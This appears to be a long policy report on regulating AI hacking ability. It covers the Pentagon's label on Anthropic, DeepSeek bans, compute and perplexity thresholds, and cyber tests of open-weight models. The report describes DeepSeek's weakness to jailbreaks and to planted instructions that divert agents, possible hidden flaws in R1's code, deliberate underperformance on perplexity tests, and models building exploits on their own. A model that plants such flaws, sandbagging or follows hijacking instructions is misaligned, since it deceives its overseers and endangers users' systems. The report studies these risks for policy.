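Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the supply-risk label "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her view, FASCSA covers subversive acts carried out by deception, and under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic must accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, shares that concern.

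The two rulings differ partly because of the statutes, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But on free speech, the rulings conflict over much the same facts. Lin's account fits the timing better, because the Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for two years without complaint, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because it made the threat depend on the contract term. Perhaps the refusal caused the break and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

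Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had apparently not answered by early December, so the FASCSA exclusion was still in force.

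Neither court relied on any finding about Claude's ability to hack. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month after the designation, and officials then wanted to use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in the spring. So the government was adopting Anthropic's best hacking model while arguing in court that it couldn't trust the company.

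### Bans and listings of Chinese developers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within about two weeks, Italy's privacy regulator had blocked the company's app, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices or agencies. Their main stated concern was users' data, which DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored in China. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

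Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2025. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would ban the DeepSeek app, and any successor from High-Flyer, on government devices. The No Adversarial AI Act would require the government to keep a list of AI from countries it considers adversaries, and would bar federal agencies from using that AI except for purposes such as research. Senator Josh Hawley went much further, proposing to ban imports of Chinese AI technology. In December, Congress used the annual defence bill to order DeepSeek's AI off Pentagon systems.

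The Commerce Department's Entity List instead restricts what companies can send to a listed firm. Commerce added the Chinese developer Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March, citing China's military modernisation. A listing makes it harder for a developer to get American chips, which may slow its next model, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the current one. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, released a new flagship model that July.

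The main official tests were run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, which compared three DeepSeek models with American ones in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

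CAISI did not report dangerous hacking ability in DeepSeek's models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model did. Most governments that had banned DeepSeek cited how its app handles users' data, which CAISI did not test because it ran downloaded copies of the models. The results predate DeepSeek's newer models.

In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike found some evidence of hidden behaviour in DeepSeek's R1 model. R1 normally wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but this rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

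Only some of these concerns depend on who made the model:

| Concern | Does it depend on the maker? | What would address it |
|---|---|---|
| A government can demand users' data | Yes, if the maker also runs the service | Running the model on someone else's servers |
| Slanted or censored answers | Mostly | Testing, or retraining the model |
| A deliberate hidden flaw | Yes, but tests may miss it | Better tests, or avoiding makers with a motive |
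| Weak resistance to jailbreaks | No | A safeguard standard for all models |
| Writing software exploits | No | A capability threshold for all models |

CAISI's most alarming figures belong in the fourth row. They are a good reason not to build a customer-facing product on R1, but an American model with the same scores would be just as unsafe.

### When the maker is evidence

The maker matters most when tests can't settle the question. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a developer has planted a hidden flaw, tests miss a share *m* of such flaws, and clean models always pass. The chance that a model that passes still has a hidden flaw is

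$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{mp}{mp + (1-p)}$$

If tests miss half of planted flaws, a developer with a 10% prior probability of having planted one still has about a 5% chance of having done so after its model passes. For a developer with a prior of 0.1%, the chance is about 0.05%. The same test results can therefore justify different decisions about the two developers. If tests missed only 1% of planted flaws, the first developer's probability would fall to about 0.1%, and its identity would matter much less.

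A developer's motives and its government's legal power over it are both reasons to raise *p*. A Chinese developer with honest intentions may still have to obey a secret order from its government. An American company can also receive secret orders, but it can turn to courts that are more independent. An American agency may also reasonably worry less about its own government's demands than about a rival's.

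A developer's security record also matters, because careless companies can do harm without meaning to. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

Governments can also restrict a named company quickly. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices 15 days after R1 came out, while CAISI's results took eight months. Banning first and testing later seems sensible for government devices, because a mistaken ban does little harm when civil servants can use another chatbot, and a leak of official data can't be undone. The same argument is much weaker for a rule that would take a model away from the public.

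### How naming developers goes wrong

Acting quickly also makes it easy for officials to decide first and find reasons later. Michael's memo came one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, and critics suspected that a similar grudge was behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models.

A company can respond to a capability or jailbreak trigger by adding safeguards or fixing the flaw, but if the trigger is the company itself, it can only bargain with officials. This gives officials leverage over matters unrelated to safety, and other companies notice. Lin's order describes a brief in which trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Favouritism is harder to detect than retaliation because a company that officials spare has no reason to sue.

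Restrictions on named companies are also easy to get around, for example through unlisted subsidiaries. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in September 2025 by automatically extending Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but that November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The rule also doesn't cover a company that is 49% owned by listed firms.

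Derived models are harder still, because it isn't clear who made them. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its political censorship and released the result as R1 1776. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A ban on DeepSeek's products might cover the Llama version but miss R1 1776, which is much closer to R1. A list of named companies would need a rule about how much retraining makes an open-weight model someone else's.

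A list also misses companies that aren't on it but whose models are just as dangerous. After a ban on DeepSeek, buyers may feel safe switching to a model that is just as easy to jailbreak.

### Checks on the power to name

Under the Entity List's published criteria, Commerce can add a company only if it has "specific and articulable facts" linking the company to activity against US national security or foreign policy interests, and a committee of several departments votes on each entry. Lin found no similar basis in Anthropic's case and asked what set Anthropic apart from other suppliers. Officials could answer that question in writing for every designation by naming the property that worries them and listing other developers that share it.

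The official who assesses the risk a company poses shouldn't also negotiate with it. Michael did both, and rated Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" while trying to close a deal with it.

Notice gives a company a chance to correct mistakes before they do damage. In a 2026 case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, the D.C. Circuit held that the government must normally show a firm its unclassified evidence and hear the firm's reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". The court left Hesai's label in place while officials redid the process. Yet the September panel accepted that urgency justified giving Anthropic no advance notice, even though the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude.

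Judicial review is the last check. Under FASCSA, a company has 60 days after notice to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). Review protects the company much less if the restriction stays in force while the court decides. Lin suspended the measures in her case 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the FASCSA exclusion had been in force for nine months by December. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, so a broadly worded statute leaves them little to enforce. Congress could narrow FASCSA by requiring evidence of deception or of control by a foreign adversary, which would still cover most of the companies Congress meant the law to reach.

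Companies restricted by name should also have a way to get the restrictions lifted. The No Adversarial AI Act would have officials update their list every 180 days and remove a product whose maker proves that no foreign adversary controls it. That would help a company listed by mistake, but a Chinese developer couldn't get off the list by making its model safer.

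## Compute, revenue and perplexity as stand-ins for capability

A government that doesn't want to name companies can base restrictions on a numerical proxy for hacking ability, such as compute, revenue or perplexity. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York all use compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The two states also use the developer's revenue. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

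### Why lawmakers use proxies

A developer has to reserve chips before it trains a model, so it knows roughly how much compute the model will take before the model exists. For a standard language model, the main training run takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Anyone who has those two figures will get about the same answer. Hacking tests come later and leave more to argue about. Revenue is easier still, since accountants already audit it.

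For years compute was also a fairly good guide to ability, because developers improved their models largely by training bigger ones on more data. That link has weakened. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Some of those models advanced the state of the art, which McCandlish attributes largely to better algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10<sup>26</sup> figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

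Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Mythos and Fable could still be above 10<sup>26</sup>, and guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If that guess is right, Opus 4.8 falls below that threshold even though, in Anthropic's tests, it found the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5 that prompted the June order.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute line misses more of the models it was meant to catch. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a line that starts at *C*<sub>0</sub> has to fall after *t* months to

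$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need to fall to about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> within two years to cover models with the same performance. The old limit on the length of encryption keys had to rise instead as computers got cheaper.

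When Anthropic supported California's law, it called the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do.

### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
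|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as a presumption | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million a year, for the heaviest duties | $500 million a year |
| Duties on cyber risk | Test the model, reduce serious risks, guard it against theft | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including some cyberattacks | Much the same as California |
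| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer can then argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its benchmark results, its autonomy and its number of business users. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first.

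The Act describes dangerous abilities only in general terms, but an accompanying Code of Practice lists "cyber offence" among four risks that signatories must always assess. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

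SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to publish a report when it releases the model. A developer that also took in more than $500 million in the previous year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover how it protects unreleased weights.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what worries people about hacking models. A single incident must cause at least $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a ransomware gang had a model write its exploits, but picked the victims and directed the attack itself, the attack would on a plain reading fall outside the cyber part of the definition, even if it did $2 billion of damage. The EU's code would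 cover it, because the code applies to models that enable large-scale attacks, whoever directs them.

New York's law largely follows California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments dropped that ban. In both states, a developer that crosses the compute threshold must make disclosures but still decides whether to release the model.

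### A cheaply trained model that can hack

Suppose a small firm builds a model called Elm. It has 50 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens of text and code, which takes

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 6 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The firm spends another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises breaking into test systems and gets a reward when it succeeds. The total is 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. On chips that each do 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, this costs about $11 million, not counting failed experiments. Suppose also that Elm writes software exploits as well as Mythos Preview does, and that the firm's revenue is $200 million.

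| Test | Line | Elm or its maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 80% of the line | Missed, unless the Commission designates Elm |
| California and New York compute | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 8% of the line | Missed |
| California and New York revenue | $500 million | 40% of the line | Missed |
| Exploit-writing test set at Mythos Preview's level | Mythos Preview's score | The same score | Caught |

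If the firm trains the next version on twice as much data, the total rises to 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The EU's presumption then applies, but Elm is still far below the threshold in both states. If a company as large as Google made Elm, California would require the company to have a framework because of its bigger models, but Elm itself would still not count as a frontier model.

The Commission's power to designate is the best legal means of dealing with Elm, but somebody first has to notice what Elm can do. The firm has no duty to run a hacking test and report the score, and a high score would only bring it extra work.

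McCandlish said that reliance on the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Outsiders can't easily check this, because developers usually keep their compute figures secret. A lower threshold might not have brought the incident under regulation anyway, since California's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or do catastrophic damage.

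### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published in 2025, duties would depend on a company's spending instead of on distinctions between models. If a company spent more than a set amount, $1 billion a year in their example, the duties would apply to the whole company.

One reason to base restrictions on the developer is that a company can be dangerous before it releases anything. Thieves might steal an unreleased model's weights, an employee might sabotage its training, or the company might run its own agents on internal systems with poor monitoring. A rule about released models would address these problems late or not at all. Bank supervisors already oversee whole companies, examining how a bank manages risk instead of approving each loan.

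It is also harder for a developer to keep its spending just below a threshold than its compute. A developer can cut the compute for one training run by 5% without losing much, but it would have to shrink its whole business to cut its research budget from $3 billion to under $1 billion. A spending trigger exempts small firms and gives large ones no reason to avoid testing.

A spending test also covers young companies better than a revenue test does. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A revenue test would exempt such a company even if it were spending heavily on a very capable model.

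The most serious objection is Elm, whose maker spends far too little for the rule to cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the richest developers generally reach new abilities first, so a regulator that watches them will see a danger before it spreads. This is a good reply when an ability is new but, as they concede, a poor one a year later. Hacking skill is now somewhere in between. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI, both very large spenders, but judging by the compute figures, a rule based on spending will probably protect less and less.

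The rule could also cover companies it has no reason to, such as a carmaker that might spend $2 billion a year on self-driving software that can't hack anything. To exclude them, a legislature could count only spending on general-purpose models, or add a low compute threshold as a second condition. The threshold would bring back some of the arguments about how to count compute that the proposal is meant to avoid, but it would be low enough that few leading developers would try to stay under it.

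A third worry is that officials with power over a whole company can use that power to retaliate against it, as Judge Lin found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. A published spending threshold gives officials less room to do this than a list of named companies does, because a company can check whether it and its rivals are over the threshold. The law would still need to limit officials' choice of duties, inspections and penalties.

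### The White House Accord

The closest thing to company-wide regulation at the federal level is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

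The voluntary safety pact's most relevant commitment on hacking is to guard against AI gaining unintended access to systems, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists alongside independent audits. This seems to respond to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but it would do less about a customer who deliberately uses a model to attack someone.

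The Accord has no known penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the agreement is "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Since then the White House has at least set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. This sequence is awkward because each company will choose its auditor a month before the standards are due. Still, anyone will be able to ask in January whether each company met the first deadline,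 which is more than the Accord's original terms seem to have allowed.

Here, a company's signature triggers the restrictions. The list includes Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which both build large models. A company that never signs, such as Elm's maker, has made no commitment.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes tracking how well models predict text, a proxy closer to the model itself. He argues that new abilities come mainly from improvements in this prediction, so developers should use it to set shared limits.

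A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, over a text of *n* tokens. Then

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

*L* is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the next four tokens of a program probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.05, so *L* is −ln(0.05)/4, or about 0.75, and the perplexity is about 2.1. The average uncertainty is slightly greater than in a choice between two equally likely tokens, which has a perplexity of 2. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, for an *L* of about 0.58.

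Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a limit and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each step up.

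Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It can therefore reveal improvements in pretraining that a compute threshold would miss. It also gives a single number for models that may differ in size, data and design.

But perplexity can fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's private code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the older rate but about seven weeks at the newer one, leaving very little time to agree on safeguards. The acceleration may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI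 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

Loss per token is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. One divides the passage into 40 tokens and the other into 50, so their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A rule that stops models with losses below 0.70 per token would stop the second model and allow the first. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would restrict Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, or by one agreed token count, fixes this. OpenAI staff quickly replied that such adjustments were possible and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

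The companies would also need to use the same test text without being able to train on it. An outside body could hold the text and run the measurement, but it would need access to unreleased models.

Developers could also game perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily make a model worse at predicting the test text while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberately making a model do worse on a known dataset would be trivial.

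### Anthropic's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and explaining why loss alone would make a poor limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

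The figures below come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). They combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure built from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

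A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but a higher loss doesn't show that it isn't. A loss limit therefore can't ensure that the models it allows lack that capability.

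Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Elm is roughly that kind of model.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, general capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for closed models, a strict cap would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over neatly, and the share of progress that continues could well rise once developers put all their effort into the stages the cap doesn't cover.

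These are strong arguments against a limit based on perplexity alone. But Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than they appear in the exchange. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside each company to check the numbers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has already begun publishing its own estimate of how much research AI does.

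### Whether text prediction tracks hacking skill

No public study appears to have compared perplexity with hacking scores across a range of models. The best available evidence combines separate results. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexities, so a perplexity limit would have applied to both or neither. Yet OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's cyber risk as low, while GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on AISI's 32-step network attack.

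Results from more recent models give some support to using perplexity as a stand-in for capability. Perplexity improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest network in every run. OpenAI also measures perplexity on computer code, which should be closer to hacking than novels or news. But the newer models also had more and better reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the gain in hacking came from better prediction.

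There is also a mathematical reason to expect perplexity to track capability only loosely. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, and *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the better perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. For example, a model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 51% ranks that token first every time, but its perplexity is worse than that of a model that gives the correct token 99% nine times out of ten and 1% the rest of the time.

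| | Cautious model | Confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Top choice is correct | 100% | 90% |
| Chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right | 100% | 0.5% |

The last row assumes that each model always writes its top choice and that errors are independent. The confident model has better perplexity but would almost never finish a 50-token exploit without a mistake. Real models aren't this extreme, and they can run their code and fix errors. This ability matters a great deal in hacking, and perplexity on a fixed text doesn't measure it.

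For hacking, perplexity seems most useful as an early warning. A sharp drop after pretraining would be a good reason to run cyber tests before a model goes any further. A regulator who took steady perplexity as proof of safety would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5.

### Outside assessment and a power to block

Dario Amodei would rely less on proxies and more on people who examine the models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and measures to pace the most advanced development. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first and AI's benefits are too great to give up.

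Under the speed limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The limit would also help address hacking risks, since testers would get weeks with a new model before it started speeding up work on its successor.

Embedded evaluators could catch a model like Elm if the law covered its developer, because they would see what the model can do, whatever it cost to train. A power to block is riskier because it needs its own trigger. If Congress let officials block any training they considered risky, the dispute of June 2026 could happen again with a firmer legal basis. A better law would tie the power to specific findings, such as a finding that a model writes exploits for hardened systems and its developer can't show that its safeguards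 work.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called them "regulatory capture", which means an industry bending regulation to its own benefit, often through rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that Sacks had already responded to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by telling the leading companies to go ahead without asking anyone's permission.

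The charge has some basis, because compliance has fixed costs. If testing and auditing cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing.

A spending or revenue threshold addresses much of this by exempting small firms, although it also exempts Elm's maker. Parts of the package would also hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, which suggests that the company isn't only trying to protect its market. A mandatory wait does the most harm to whichever company has the strongest model, because competitors can use the time to catch up. The lower compute threshold that Anthropic recommends would, by its own account, cover more Claude models than rival ones. And the power to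 block would go to a government that had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and shut down two of its models.

Regulatory capture could still happen later, when officials write the detailed standards and the largest companies supply most of the expertise. Large developers already had a similar advantage with the White House's unpublished framework. If Congress passes something like Amodei's plan, Congress could require officials to publish each draft standard and accept comments from any developer, including those too small for the rules to cover.

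## Open-weight models, which cannot be recalled

A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. By late 2026 the best open-weight models could attack simulated networks about as well as the closed models of that June, so regulators can no longer treat them as a minor exception.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

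Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor that copy, run classifiers on its requests or ban its users, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often train it away. The developer can't repair old copies either, so it can only publish a better version and hope people switch.

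Open-weight models also benefit honest users. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending its code to an outside company, and no developer or government can take the model away.

Running a large model still takes serious hardware. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5 = 1.4 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

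or 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Many attackers will therefore rent the model from a hosting company, which can monitor them if it chooses to.

### How well open models hack

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI examined the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in 1 of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, and step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

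Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It failed to run its own code in any of ExploitBench's 41 cases, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. Given that result, its true success rate is probably below 9%, so luck can't explain the gap. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same pattern. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on long attacks but had no verified solution in the hardest set of challenges.

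The Chinese developer Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself. The team works for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but independent researchers at Epoch AI found something similar.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built a web page that stole a file from any Firefox user who opened it. The attack worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. But the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on experiments and building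 the test environment, and a similar sum spent on attacking Chrome produced nothing.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that Kimi completed one small corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed the Zero Energy range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did complete. With so few attempts, either model could be somewhat better than the other. None of the networks had human defenders.

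Nobody appears to have published a cyber test of either of two recent Western open models, Large 4 from the French company Mistral and Ergo from Amazon. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Ergo is probably weaker than Kimi at hacking too, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

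Testers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that did about as well as the new open one, then counting the months between their releases.

| Tester | Open model | Closed model it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same 70 tasks | 5 months |
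| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of their time | Epoch's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three new ranges | About 5 months, to the release of Kimi's weights |

AISI gave each model five attempts at every short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It trusts these results more than its range results because it has far more tasks than ranges. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened by July 2026. In December, AISI thought the lag had "broadly held" since then. Barry gives the Epoch figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

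A single number doesn't show differences between skills. By July, Kimi K3 could sometimes finish The Last Ones, as Mythos Preview had in April, but it was still far behind at writing exploits. That autumn, however, GLM-5.3 was breaking into Firefox.

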